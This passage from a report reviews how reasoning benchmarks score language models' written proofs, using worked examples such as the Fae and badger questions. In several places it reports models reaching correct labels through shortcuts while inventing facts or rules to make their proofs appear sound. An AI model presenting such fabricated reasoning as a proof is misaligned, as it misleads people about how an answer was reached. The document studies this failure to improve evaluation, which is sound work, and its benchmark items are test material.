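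A valid tree can also get a low steps score. If the gold tree draws its conclusion from three sentences at once, and the model combines two of them first and then adds the third, the model's tree scores 100% on leaves but 0% on steps. When the researchers rated 50 trees by hand, they judged 58% fully correct, compared with 35.6% under the automatic overall score. The similarity measure makes mistakes too. In a check against 300 hand-scored examples, it accepted 88% of the good sentences and about one in five of the bad ones. Later work, including *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022), still uses these scores.

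### Testing each sentence

For PrOntoQA, Saparov and He instead test whether each sentence the model writes follows from what came before, and use the gold proof mainly to decide whether the sentence was useful. Their program works in four stages.

1. It parses each sentence into logic. A small grammar produced the benchmark's English from formulas, so running the grammar in reverse turns "Cats are carnivores" back into ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)). The context, the gold proof and the model's proof all go through this stage.
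2. It takes the model's sentences in order and tests whether each is provable from the context and the sentences it has already accepted. To prove "Fae is a carnivore", it looks for a rule that ends in "carnivore", finds the rule about cats, and then tries to prove "Fae is a cat" in the same way.
3. It classifies the sentence by validity, atomicity and utility.
4. It looks for a path of acceptable steps from the premises to the gold proof's conclusion. If there is one, the proof is correct.

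A proof step is strictly valid if it follows by the kinds of inference found in the gold proofs, which only repeat premises and apply modus ponens. It is broadly valid if it needs a further rule of logic, and invalid if the program cannot prove it. The only further rule the program tries is chaining, which derives "cats are mammals" from "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals". A correct proof by contradiction would therefore count as invalid, though Saparov and He saw no further rule besides chaining in the models' answers.

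A step is atomic if it takes exactly one inference. Repeating a premise counts as a step, so the gold proof about Fae has five steps even though it has only two hops. A model that goes straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" leaves out "Cats are carnivores", so its second sentence is non-atomic.

In the utility test, a step is "misleading" if its premises are in the gold proof but its conclusion is not. Otherwise it is "correct". The table shows the results of all three tests for steps in the Fae question.

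| Step | What the model wrote just before | Validity | Atomic | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a carnivore. | Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores. | Strict | Yes | Correct |
| Fae is a carnivore. | Fae is a cat. | Strict | No | Correct |
| Fae is a mammal. | Fae is a carnivore. Carnivores are mammals. | Strict | Yes | Misleading |
| Every cat is not herbivorous. | Fae is a cat. | Broad | No | Correct |
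| Every cat is a mammal. | Fae is a cat. | Broad | No | Misleading |
| Every carnivore is a cat. | Fae is a carnivore. | Invalid | | |

Saparov and He call a step canonical if it is strictly valid, atomic and correct, like the one in the top row. They label a step misleading only at the point where a proof leaves the gold route, so an answer can have a high share of canonical steps and still never resolve the query. In one example, the OpenAI model InstructGPT was asked whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. After reaching "Alex is a dumpus", it needed only the rule "Every dumpus is not hot". It used "Dumpuses are vumpuses" instead, later added a rule it had not been given, "Numpuses are jompuses", and ended by concluding that Alex is feisty. Saparov and He count one misleading step in this answer and describe most of its steps as canonical.

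Their four accuracy metrics avoid this problem by requiring a path to the conclusion. They differ in which steps the path may contain.

| Metric | Steps allowed on the path |
|---|---|
| Strict | Canonical steps only |
| "Skip" | Canonical steps, and strictly valid correct steps that are not atomic |
| Broad | Canonical steps, and broadly valid steps |
| Valid | Any strictly or broadly valid step |

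All four metrics ignore sentences off the path, so a proof that counts as correct may contain invalid steps, as Saparov and He point out. There is a good case for this leniency, since someone who abandons a false lead and then finds the right route has still proved the conclusion. But it makes these metrics less strict than the verified solution rate that Nwadike and colleagues recommend, which requires every step to be valid. Tong and colleagues report both kinds of score, one for the whole text, including abandoned branches, and one for the final proof alone. In their sample, one of the 82 gold proofs of true statements failed the whole-text check but passed the final-proof check, because the search program had tried an invalid branch and then abandoned it.

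A more serious weakness is that the second stage searches back through as many inferences as it needs. Suppose a model writes only "Fae is not herbivorous" and then "True". According to the published pseudocode, the program would find both hops in the context and count the proof as correct under "skip" and valid accuracy. It would also count the faulty proof that goes through "mammals are not herbivorous" as correct, rejecting that sentence but accepting the conclusion because the context supports it by another route. In both cases the program supplies the proof, and the model does little more than give the label. Strict accuracy rules this out by requiring every sentence to be one inference away from something already accepted.

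### Counting the rules a proof uses

Kazemi and colleagues tested whether models could handle conflicting rules. Under Rule 1 in one BoardgameQA question, the frog builds a power plant if it has more money than the lion and the dog combined, which it does. Under Rule 2, which takes precedence, anything that attacks the cat's fields does not build one. Nothing in the question shows the frog attacking the fields, so Rule 1 applies. A proof has to apply Rule 1 and explain why Rule 2 does not block it.

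Two scores compare a model's proof with the gold proof. Rule F1 compares the set of rules that the model used to derive new facts with the set used in the gold proof. Conflict F1 compares the pairs of conflicting rules that each proof resolves. In the frog question, the gold proof has one such pair, Rules 1 and 2.

In one of the paper's examples, Google's PaLM 540B predicted the right label but gave a wrong proof. The question was whether a badger falls on a square of the mouse. Under Rule 5, it does if the cougar negotiates a deal with the badger and the pelican shouts at the badger. The model used Rule 1 to show that the cougar negotiates, then applied Rule 5 without showing that the pelican shouts. Showing that requires Rule 3, which conflicts with Rule 4. The gold proof therefore uses Rules 1, 3 and 5, while the model's proof uses only Rules 1 and 5, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3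 and Rule F1 is 0.8. The model also claimed to resolve a conflict between Rules 5 and 4, which does not exist, and missed the one between Rules 3 and 4, so its Conflict F1 is 0.

A Rule F1 of 0.8 is high for a proof that leaves out half of what it had to show. Even a proof with a perfect score can be invalid, because Rule F1 does not measure how the proof uses each rule. Suppose a model argues that Fae is a cat, that every carnivore is a cat, that Fae is therefore a carnivore, and that Fae is therefore not herbivorous. Its Rule F1 is 1.0 because it used both gold rules and no others, but it read the rule about cats backward. Models do make this mistake. In another BoardgameQA question, a seahorse surrenders to the swan if it has a basketball that fits in a certain box. PaLM had already shown that the seahorse surrenders, and concluded from this that it has such a basketball. But the ball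 in the question is 27 inches across and the shortest side of the box is 23.9 inches, so the ball does not fit.

In BoardgameQA, Kazemi and colleagues computed these scores only for questions that have a gold proof and that the model labeled correctly. In the notation used earlier, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA estimate v, the share of all questions for which the model gives a correct proof, while BoardgameQA estimates something closer to v/A, the share of correctly labeled questions for which it does. If a model labels 60% of provable questions correctly and gives good proofs for 80% of those, it has good proofs for 48% of all provable questions.

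### Reading proofs by hand

Rule counts can miss invalid steps, so Kazemi and colleagues also read 50 proofs per model and judged whether each was correct. They call the result overall proof accuracy. A reader can accept an unusual but valid proof, forgive an omitted rule, and notice a rule applied backward.

The main drawback of checking proofs by hand is scale. Saparov and He ran 48 experiments with 400 questions each, which produced 19,200 proofs, far too many to read. With a sample of 50, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only large differences between models can be detected reliably. Readers may also disagree about how large a gap is acceptable in a proof. Kazemi and colleagues list the kinds of error they found, such as proving only half of a conjunction, but give no rule for deciding when a skipped step makes a proof wrong.

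### Four versions of the Fae proof

The methods are easiest to compare on the same proofs. Each version below ends with "Fae is not herbivorous" and the right label.

- **Skipped rule:** Fae is a cat. Fae is a carnivore. Carnivores are not herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous.
- **Detour:** Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore. Carnivores are mammals. Fae is a mammal. Carnivores are not herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous.
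- **Merged rules:** Cats are carnivores. Carnivores are not herbivorous. Every cat is not herbivorous. Fae is a cat. Fae is not herbivorous.
- **Reversed rule:** Fae is a cat. Every carnivore is a cat. Fae is a carnivore. Carnivores are not herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous.

The table's PrOntoQA rows follow the published pseudocode. The other automatic scores identify supplied rules by number, so for them the table counts "Every carnivore is a cat" as a use of the rule about cats. Conflict F1 does not apply because no rules in this question conflict.

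| Scoring rule | Skipped rule | Detour | Merged rules | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, exact match | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| EntailmentBank, leaves | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EntailmentBank, steps | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EntailmentBank, overall | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| PrOntoQA, strict | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| PrOntoQA, "skip" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
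| PrOntoQA, broad | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| PrOntoQA, valid | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| BoardgameQA, Rule F1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Careful reader | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

No automatic pass-or-fail rule agrees with the careful reader on all four proofs. Exact matching gets all of them wrong. It rejects the three valid proofs because they differ from the gold proof, and it accepts the invalid one because the proof cites the rule by number, which stays the same even if the model reads the rule backwards. In ProofWriter's own format, a model could not write out the reversed rule, so a misreading would show only if it led to a wrong conclusion.

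"Skip" and valid accuracy accept the proof with the reversed rule for a different reason. The program rejects "Every carnivore is a cat", but it then accepts "Fae is a carnivore" because the context contains the correct rule, "Every cat is a carnivore". Strict and broad accuracy require the proof to state that rule, so they reject this proof. They also reject the proof that skips the rule, even though it contains no false statement.

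### Problems with relying on a gold proof

Many questions have more than one valid proof. Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021), in *multiPRover*, found that up to 13% of the questions in the datasets they used, forerunners of ProofWriter, had several. They trained models to produce the whole set of proofs and scored the result against the whole gold set. ProofWriter also lists every proof of each provable question, which is feasible because its facts and rules are simple. PrOntoQA arranges its categories in a single line, so each question has only one proof by modus ponens. EntailmentBank treats the gold tree as the only valid one, apart from changes of order. In its hardest task, models choose from a large collection of sentences. The researchers removed sentences that closely resembled the gold leaves, to reduce the number of other valid trees that models could build. Wu, Zhang and colleagues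 (2026), in *LogicGraph*, list between 2 and 19 proofs per question but check answers with a theorem prover instead of matching them to the list.

People leave out obvious steps when they explain their reasoning, so a metric that requires every step may penalize a model for writing normally. The "skip" metric was designed to allow such omissions, but it doesn't limit how many steps a model may skip. A limit would be easy to add, since the pseudocode already counts the inferences behind each sentence. A limit of two or three inferences per sentence would allow the missing rule about cats but still reject an answer that states only the conclusion.

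Questions labeled "unknown" have no gold proof to match. In ProofWriter, a model earns full credit on them by writing "None", which requires only the right label. One of its main test sets has about 8,000 unprovable questions out of 20,000, so up to 40% of the overall proof accuracy can come from questions where the model has proved nothing. Tong and colleagues have their models write out the failed search that leads to a negative verdict. Lean can check each step of that search, but as they note, a correct verdict of failure does not prove that the statement is false, since the model might have stopped before trying everything.

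Proofs of "true" and "false" can contain the same kind of gap. The frog proof depends on the claim that nothing shows the frog attacking the fields. ProofWriter has a node for facts that count as false because they can't be proved. Checking such a claim means going through every fact and rule in the question, so a reader who sees only the proof can't check it.

PrOntoQA's method also depends on simple sentences. If a model writes "Being a cat, Fae lives on meat", the grammar cannot parse the sentence and the program marks it as incorrect. Saparov and He made this less likely by putting eight solved questions in each prompt, so that the models would copy the style of the gold proofs. This is harder with a benchmark like FOLIO, whose sentences follow no fixed grammar. Alternatively, a language model can translate each sentence into logic and a program can test the result, as Ansari and Liza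 did with human proofs. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a system of this kind and compares its verdicts on individual steps with the researchers' own. The system's F1 score was 94% on a later version of PrOntoQA and 91% on ProofWriter, but 84% on FOLIO, where the language is less regular.

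## What did the first comparisons of labels and proofs find?

Three studies from 2022 and 2023 compared models' labels with their written proofs and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Saparov and He tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT on PrOntoQA and concluded that label accuracy is a good measure of reasoning. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, found that Google's PaLM usually gave a faulty proof on ProofWriter even when its label was correct. Kazemi and colleagues also found that many correct labels on BoardgameQA came with wrong proofs. Newer models overtook all of these long ago, so the studies' percentages are out of date. The reasons for the conflict still matter because they can affect any comparison of labels and proofs.

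### Forty-eight experiments on PrOntoQA

Saparov and He varied the number of hops (one, three or five), the order of the sentences in the context, and whether the categories were invented, real, or real but scrambled. They ran InstructGPT on all 18 combinations. The other 30 experiments used five smaller or earlier versions of GPT-3.

They then plotted label accuracy against each of their four proof scores. Label accuracy tracked "skip" and valid accuracy, the two scores that allow skipped steps, but it tracked strict and broad accuracy poorly. They concluded that labels are a suitable measure of reasoning and that valid accuracy, the most permissive score, is the best measure of a proof. The argument is partly circular, because they use the agreement between labels and valid accuracy to justify both measures. They do have a separate reason to allow skipped steps, which is that people skip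 them too.

InstructGPT usually got individual reasoning steps right. Saparov and He report that on five-hop questions about invented creatures, 93.2% of its steps were strictly valid, 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. These figures total 101.5%, so at least one must be slightly wrong, but invalid steps were clearly rare.

Even when few steps are invalid, many long proofs can contain an error. A five-hop gold proof has 11 steps, counting the premises it repeats. If each step had a 5.9% chance of being invalid, independent of the others, only 51% of 11-step proofs would contain no invalid step. The real share was probably higher, because a model that makes one invalid step tends to make more in the same proof.

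Most failed proofs first went wrong at a valid step. Saparov and He identified the first non-canonical step in each failed proof. In InstructGPT's proofs, this step was far more often misleading than invalid. A misleading step follows from the context but departs from the gold proof. Smaller models were more likely to go wrong first by making an invalid step or skipping one.

In one example, InstructGPT had to determine whether Polly, an impus, is angry. It correctly worked out in four hops that Polly is a yumpus. The context contained the rule "Each yumpus is angry", which would have finished the proof, but in one sampled answer the model instead followed the rule "Yumpuses are vumpuses" and moved through three more categories. It then made up a rule that wumpuses are not angry and answered "False". All eight hops before the made-up rule were valid, but the last four were not needed for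 the proof.

Saparov and He tried two ways to improve InstructGPT's proofs on 100 questions of the hardest kind, with five hops, invented categories and rules listed in the reverse of the order the proof needs. The model's valid accuracy on such questions had been 54.5%. Sampling 40 answers to each question and keeping the proof with the highest total probability gave 56%. Putting examples of backtracking from dead ends in the prompt gave 55%. Neither change was statistically significant. Sampling failed because the model often gave its wrong proofs a higher probability than its right ones.

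InstructGPT did much better with real categories, and its score did not fall between three hops and five. Saparov and He think it used prior knowledge of animals to skip some hops. With scrambled categories, it did slightly worse than with invented ones. Its higher score on real categories therefore partly reflects prior knowledge. Skipped hops may also help explain why strict accuracy tracked the labels so poorly, since a proof that leaves out a hop can end with the right label but fails the strict test.

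### Fifty proofs from ProofWriter

In the LAMBADA paper, Kazemi and colleagues gave PaLM 540B a few solved questions with proofs, then tested it on the part of ProofWriter that needs up to five hops. One version of the test left out the "unknown" questions, so every statement could be either proved or disproved. PaLM's label accuracy on this version hardly fell as the required proofs got longer. To find out why, the researchers read PaLM's proofs for 50 randomly chosen questions that it had labeled correctly.

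Of the 50 proofs, 14 (28%) were correct. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 17% to 42%, but even at 42%, most of the right labels would have come with a wrong proof. PaLM made up a fact or a rule in 48% of the answers.

In one question, the query is "The bear likes the cow". According to the facts, the dog is young and blue. Under one rule, anyone young and blue likes the bear. Under another, if someone blue likes the bear, then the bear likes the cow. The proof therefore takes two hops. PaLM predicted the right label, but instead of giving this proof, it wrongly wrote that the facts state that the bear likes the cow.

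The query in this question repeats the conclusion of a rule word for word. The researchers found such a match in 9.2% of the questions needing at least one hop, and 98.9% of those were labeled "proved". A model could therefore answer "proved" whenever there was a match, without checking the rule's conditions. The word "not" was another clue, because most queries that contained it were disproved and most of the others were proved.

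Some of the wrong proofs were much closer to correct. Another question states that the bear sees the mouse, that anyone who sees the mouse chases the bear, and that anyone who chases the bear sees the squirrel. It follows that the bear chases itself and therefore sees the squirrel. PaLM wrote that the bear chases *the mouse*, and then misquoted the next rule as "someone chases the mouse then they see the squirrel". Together, the two errors still lead to the correct conclusion, and the answer has the right number of steps in the right order. The proof is invalid, but PaLM got much more of it right than in the question about the cow.

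PaLM also mishandled rules with two conditions. In a question about whether Charlie is nice, it applied the rule that anything nice and green is white after establishing only that Charlie is green. It then used the conclusion that Charlie is white in its proof that Charlie is nice, the condition it had not established. A valid proof takes one hop, because Charlie is young and green, and one of the rules is that young, green things are nice.

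The researchers also had PaLM write its proofs backward, from the query to the premises. Label accuracy stayed about the same overall and improved on the version without "unknown" questions, but the proofs were much worse. If PaLM had been getting its labels from its proofs, worse proofs should have led to worse labels. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have relied more heavily on shortcuts when it wrote proofs backward.

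LAMBADA, the method that gives the paper its name, makes the label depend on the proof. A program starts from the query, looks for rules that could establish it, and then tries to establish the conditions of those rules in the same way. It uses PaLM only for small tasks:

- checking whether a fact settles a statement
- finding the rules whose conclusions match a statement
- splitting a rule into its conditions
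- checking whether a rule supports the statement or its negation

The program answers "proved" or "disproved" only when the search succeeds, and otherwise answers "unknown". In a shorter workshop version of *LAMBADA*, Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2023) report that 94% of its proofs were correct, in a sample of 50 questions that it had labeled correctly. They also give label accuracy for both methods:

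| Benchmark | Hops | PaLM writing the whole proof | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, with "unknown" | 0 | 77% | 98% |
| ProofWriter, with "unknown" | Up to 1 | 59% | 90% |
| ProofWriter, with "unknown" | Up to 2 | 58% | 87% |
| ProofWriter, with "unknown" | Up to 3 | 54% | 82% |
| ProofWriter, with "unknown" | Up to 5 | 50% | 72% |
| PrOntoQA | 1 | 90% | 98% |
| PrOntoQA | 3 | 76% | 99% |
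| PrOntoQA | 5 | 70% | 96% |

Both columns use the same language model, so PaLM's faulty proofs do not mean it could not carry out the individual steps. It had much more trouble when it had to work out which steps to take and write the whole proof at once. This matches Saparov and He's finding that InstructGPT's steps were mostly valid but its planning was poor.

With "unknown" questions included, PaLM's label accuracy fell as the number of hops rose. One likely reason is that the word "not" no longer revealed the label, since many queries were now labeled "unknown" whether or not they contained it. Another is that an "unknown" question has no natural proof for a model to imitate.

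### The badger and the pelican

Kazemi and colleagues examined proofs from three models on two-hop questions in BoardgameQA. They trained T5, an older Google model, to write the proof and then the label. They used prompt tuning for PaLM 62B, training a prompt while leaving the model unchanged. They gave PaLM 540B three solved questions and no training on the task. As in the LAMBADA study, they checked proofs only where the label was right.

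All three models were fairly good at choosing the rules needed for the proof. PaLM 540B was poor at resolving conflicts between rules, while the two trained systems were much better at it. All three often gave correct labels with wrong proofs, though the prompt-tuned model did this less often than the others.

The badger proof is one of the wrong proofs that PaLM 540B gave with a correct label, and it scored 0.8 on Rule F1. Rule 5 requires both the cougar's deal with the badger and the pelican's shout. The table compares what a proof has to show with what PaLM wrote.

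| What a proof has to show | What PaLM wrote |
|---|---|
| The cougar convinces the ostrich and smiles at the beetle, so by Rule 1 it negotiates a deal with the badger. | The same |
| By Rule 3, the pelican shouts at the badger. | Nothing |
| Rule 4 takes precedence over Rule 3 but does not apply, because nothing shows the pelican bringing an oil tank for the shark. | Rule 5 takes precedence over Rule 4. |
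| Both conditions of Rule 5 hold, so the badger falls on a square of the mouse. | Rule 5 applies, so the badger falls on a square of the mouse. |

Rules 4 and 5 cannot contradict each other. Under Rule 4, any animal that brings an oil tank for the shark does not shout at the badger, while Rule 5 is about where the badger falls. The question ranks Rule 4 above Rule 3, and PaLM seems to have linked Rule 4 to a conflict without identifying the right one.

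The label "proved" was right only because the pelican shouts. If the question also said that the pelican brings an oil tank for the shark, Rule 4 would apply and override Rule 3, the pelican would not shout, and the label would be wrong. PaLM's proof could stay the same, because it mentions the pelican only when it quotes Rule 5.

Checking proofs only when the label is right also misses some of the worst ones. The one-hop and two-hop test sets each had 1,000 questions, about 333 of them "unknown", meaning that no proof existed. The prompt-tuned model, which had done best when its label was right, correctly labeled 268 of the unknown questions in the one-hop set but only 2 in the two-hop set. It tended to make up proofs for the rest. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that when there are too many possible routes to rule out, a model picks one that might lead to a proof. Label accuracy does count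 these cases as errors, because each made-up proof leads to a wrong label.

### Why the results differ

Saparov and He tested whether experiments with higher label accuracy also had higher proof accuracy, while the two Google studies measured the share of right labels that had a correct proof behind them. That share can be low even when label accuracy and proof accuracy are strongly correlated. For example, if a model guesses between two labels at random whenever it has no valid proof, its label accuracy rises linearly with its proof accuracy. But if it has valid proofs for 40% of the questions, its label accuracy is 70%, and only 57% of its right labels have a valid proof.

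The mix of models also made a correlation more likely. Saparov and He found that only InstructGPT did better than chance, so their 48 experiments compared one fairly capable model with five weak ones. Almost any two measures of ability would rise together across such a group. The correlation is useful for ranking models, but it is little help in judging whether a particular right answer has a valid proof.

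The benchmarks also differed in how many clues to the label their questions contained. Saparov and He added a distractor to each PrOntoQA question, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate" when the query is about being a vertebrate, to keep models from guessing the label by matching words. Without these distractors, InstructGPT's labels were almost perfect. With them, a model that made a mistake in its proof had few other clues to the label and often got it wrong, so label accuracy tracked proof accuracy.

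Once the "unknown" questions were removed, ProofWriter had no such protection against shortcuts based on the word "not" or the matching rule. If PaLM's label accuracy was 80% and 28% of its correct labels had correct proofs, it would have proved about 22% of all the questions. It would still have labeled 74% of the others correctly, well above the 50% expected from random guessing. Shortcuts could explain much of that excess, and near misses, like the proof about the squirrel, could explain some of it.

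The definition of a correct proof may matter even more. Under valid accuracy, Saparov and He's program can fill in a missing derivation, so a model that skipped the proof and guessed at random between "Fae is herbivorous" and "Fae is not herbivorous" would score 50%. If the program could handle rules with two conditions, it would also accept PaLM's answer about the bear and the cow, because that conclusion follows from the context. A human reader rejected the same answer because PaLM had invented the fact it relied on.

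Valid accuracy must therefore stay close to label accuracy, because a model that states the right conclusion to a provable question usually passes. Strict accuracy would reject the proof about the cow, but it also rejects sound proofs that leave out an obvious rule. The share of proofs that a careful reader would accept probably lies between the two scores. On the five-hop questions with invented categories, the leniency of valid accuracy may not have mattered much, because only 2.4% of InstructGPT's steps skipped anything.

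Sample size explains less of the difference. The margin of error is at most about five percentage points for each PrOntoQA experiment, and much larger for the Google researchers' samples of 50 proofs. But if a large majority of a model's proofs were correct, a random sample of 50 would be very unlikely to contain only 14 correct ones.

The studies also used different models, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the benchmarks. The LAMBADA researchers ran PaLM on PrOntoQA, where its label accuracy on five-hop questions was 70%, but they reported proof accuracy only for ProofWriter. Checking 50 of PaLM's PrOntoQA proofs by the same standard would have separated the effect of the benchmark from that of the model.

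## Can a theorem prover check proofs written in plain language?

A theorem prover is a program that searches for a formal derivation of a statement from given premises. It can test a written proof without a gold proof, but it accepts only formulas, so the question and answer must first be translated. Saparov and He's grammar handles only simple sentences, so newer systems translate with a language model, which handles freer English but adds a new source of error.

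### From sentences to formulas

To check the faulty answer about Fae from earlier, "Fae is a cat. Cats are mammals. Mammals are not herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous. True.", the translator turns the context, the query and each sentence of the answer into first-order logic. It has to use the same names throughout, because a prover would treat "carnivore" and "meat_eater" as unrelated properties.

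The prover then gives each step the entailment test from earlier, looking for a contradiction between the premises and the step's denial. For "Cats are mammals", the test goes like this:

1. If the step is false, some cat is not a mammal. Call it c, so cat(c) and ¬mammal(c).
2. The context says that each cat is a carnivore, so carnivore(c).
3. It also says that carnivores are mammals, so mammal(c).
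4. This contradicts ¬mammal(c), so the step follows from the context.

"Mammals are not herbivorous" fails this test. If it is false, some mammal is herbivorous, and nothing in the context rules that out. The prover then assumes the step is true and again finds no contradiction, so the verdict is "unknown". If the model had written "Fae is herbivorous", the second test would have produced a contradiction and the verdict would be "false". With more complicated formulas, a prover may run out of time before reaching a verdict.

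### Six classes of answer

MATP, the system in *Beyond Correctness*, uses GPT-4o as its translator and Vampire as its prover. The researchers ran it on ten models' answers to 1,083 questions, 10,830 answers in all. Of the questions, 384 came from PrOntoQA-OOD (a later version of PrOntoQA with more rules of inference), 344 from ProofWriter and 355 from FOLIO. None had the label "unknown". Five of the models were general-purpose, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and five were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. All ten are now well behind the best current models.

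MATP marks each step true, false or unknown based on the question's premises. It then checks whether the true steps settle the query without the premises. It uses these results and the label to sort each answer into one of six classes. In the table below, the T1 and F2 examples apply the definitions to the Fae question, and the other examples come from the paper.

| Class | Label | All steps true? | True steps settle the query? | Example |
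|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Right | Yes | Yes | The gold proof about Fae |
| T2 | Right | No | Yes | GPT-4o proves that the dog needs the bear, but adds the unsupported claim that the dog eats itself. |
| T3 | Right | Yes | No | The query is "Fiona is not big", but GPT-3.5 Turbo argues that Anne is big. |
| T4 | Right | No | No | A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 makes up information to link Sally to a chain of categories. |
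| F1 | Wrong | Yes | Not considered | GPT-4o correctly derives that Bob is white, then gives the wrong label. |
| F2 | Wrong | No | Not considered | "Fae is a cat. Cats are herbivorous. Fae is herbivorous. False." |

MATP's F1 scores for judging single steps, given earlier, average 90%. They come from 600 answers in which three of the researchers labeled the steps by hand. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, prompted to judge the same steps, each averaged about 47%.

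The measure probably exaggerates this gap. It computes a separate F1 for "true", "false" and "unknown" and averages them, giving rare verdicts the same weight as common ones. Suppose all 200 steps in a sample are true and a judge marks one of them "unknown". The judge's F1 is 99.7% for "true" and zero for "unknown", so the average of the two is about 50%. Many of the prompted judges' scores were close to 50% or 33%, which is consistent with this effect. MATP itself scored only 52% on DeepSeek-R1's ProofWriter answers.

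A second test gives a fairer comparison. The researchers took 200 gold proofs from PrOntoQA-OOD and altered 150 to get 50 examples of each class from T1 to T4. MATP classified 99% correctly, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-4o 81%. The sentences are easy to translate, so MATP's 99% is close to a best case.

Among the ten models, general and reasoning models had similar label accuracy on easy questions but wrote proofs of different quality. More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's answers on PrOntoQA-OOD were T1, while general models such as Llama 3.1 8B often gave the right label without steps that settled the query. On ProofWriter, the reasoning models also gave some T3 or T4 answers, and on FOLIO every model gave more T2 and T4 answers.

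Label accuracy could hardly have distinguished between the models on PrOntoQA-OOD, because every query in it is true. A model that always answered "True" would score 100% without proving anything.

### Would a bare conclusion pass?

MATP checks whether a step follows from the question's premises by any derivation, so it has the same weakness as PrOntoQA's "skip" and valid accuracy. The published algorithms would class a proof that consists only of "Fae is not herbivorous" as T1, the same class as the gold proof, because that sentence follows from the premises and answers the query. The paper describes no filter against such answers, although it mentions skipped steps as a minor fault in some T1 answers.

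The faulty proof about Fae would be T2. The paper describes T2 answers as ones that become valid proofs once the bad steps are removed. That is true of the answer about the dog and the bear, where another animal, the tiger, eats the dog and so satisfies the rule. But removing the bad step from the Fae proof leaves only the statements that Fae is a cat, that cats are mammals and that Fae is not herbivorous, which don't form an argument. T2 therefore includes both harmless slips and proofs that depend on a made-up rule.

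MATP can put an answer in T3 or T4 only if the answer never states the right conclusion in a form that MATP can translate. Some of the difference between general and reasoning models may therefore come from how they end their answers. The paper's T4 example is hard to reconcile with its algorithms. The answer ends "Therefore, Sally is a romrus". If that statement was the query, it was true, and MATP should have put the answer in T2. The query may have been something else, or the program may be stricter than the paper describes.

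MATP would also handle proofs by contradiction poorly. To remove speculation, it discards sentences containing expressions such as "possible" or "contradict", so it may discard the sentence that completes the proof. If a proof opens with "Suppose Fae is herbivorous", MATP would probably mark the supposition as a false step.

In a stricter test, *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model list the premises and earlier conclusions behind each step, along with any background knowledge it needs, such as that a father is a parent. A solver then checks whether the step follows from these statements alone. The table shows label accuracy and the average share of steps that the solver did not verify.

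| Benchmark | GPT-5 nano, right labels | GPT-5 nano, unverified steps | Gemini 2.5, right labels | Gemini 2.5, unverified steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 11% | 99% | 64% |
| ProofWriter | 100% | 25% | 88% | 65% |
| FOLIO | 72% | 39% | 79% | 76% |

Unverified steps include those that the solver could not decide and those that the system failed to translate, so an unverified step may still be valid. Many of Gemini's unverified steps probably needed only clearer wording. When Hu and colleagues sent the solver's feedback to the model and had it rewrite the failed steps, Gemini's unverified steps on FOLIO fell from 76% to 28%, while its label accuracy hardly changed (79% before and 78% after).

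### Questions with many proofs

A prover can accept any valid proof, so it suits questions that have several. In *LogicGraph*, Wu and colleagues define a proof by the set of premises it needs. The set must imply the conclusion, and no smaller part of it can do so. In their example, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort. The escort proof needs two premises and fails if either is missing.

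A program built the 900 questions backward from their conclusions, using seven basic forms of argument. It gave every new premise a fresh symbol so that the premises could not combine into unplanned proofs. A language model then turned the formulas into stories about subjects such as clinical trials and insurance. Each question has 2 to 19 proofs, which average about six steps.

The researchers asked models for as many independent proofs as they could find. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translated the answers for the theorem prover Prover9, which tested whether each step follows from the premises it cites and whether the premises used in the whole proof imply the conclusion. The verdicts matched those of human experts on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of proofs. Language models acting as judges matched the experts on at most 87.2% of steps and 83.9% of proofs, even though they could see reference proofs.

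| Model | Questions with at least one valid proof | Share of its proofs that were valid | Share of the known proofs it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91% | 77% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 88% | 77% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61% | 52% | 17% |
| o3 | 58% | 51% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 10% | 6% |

Every conclusion in LogicGraph is provable, so a label score would be useless, as on PrOntoQA-OOD. The models differ clearly in their proofs. The measure in the first column is somewhat lenient, because a model can submit several attempts and needs only one to be valid. About half of o3's proofs were invalid.

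Even the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, found only 70% of the proofs when a question had two to four, and 48% when it had eight or more. Its chance of finding at least one was slightly higher on questions with more proofs. Low coverage is evidence of a narrow search, but it does not make the proofs a model did write any less valid. Invalid proofs are a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues found that models often made up an intermediate claim, or left out a premise, to reach a conclusion they had been told to prove.

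In one answer, QwQ-32B drew a conclusion from two correct statements without citing the rule that connects them. Prover9 rejected the step, but MATP would have accepted it because the rule was among the question's premises. Testing against cited premises still does not limit how much reasoning a step can skip. A model that cited all the right premises and went straight to the conclusion would pass, even though the prover had done the reasoning.

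### When the formulas misstate the question

A prover checks only the formulas it receives. If the translator misread the English, the formal proof can be valid but prove a different claim. On PrOntoQA-OOD and ProofWriter, GPT-4o translated almost every premise correctly, and MATP failed to analyze only about 1% of answers, compared with 32% on FOLIO.

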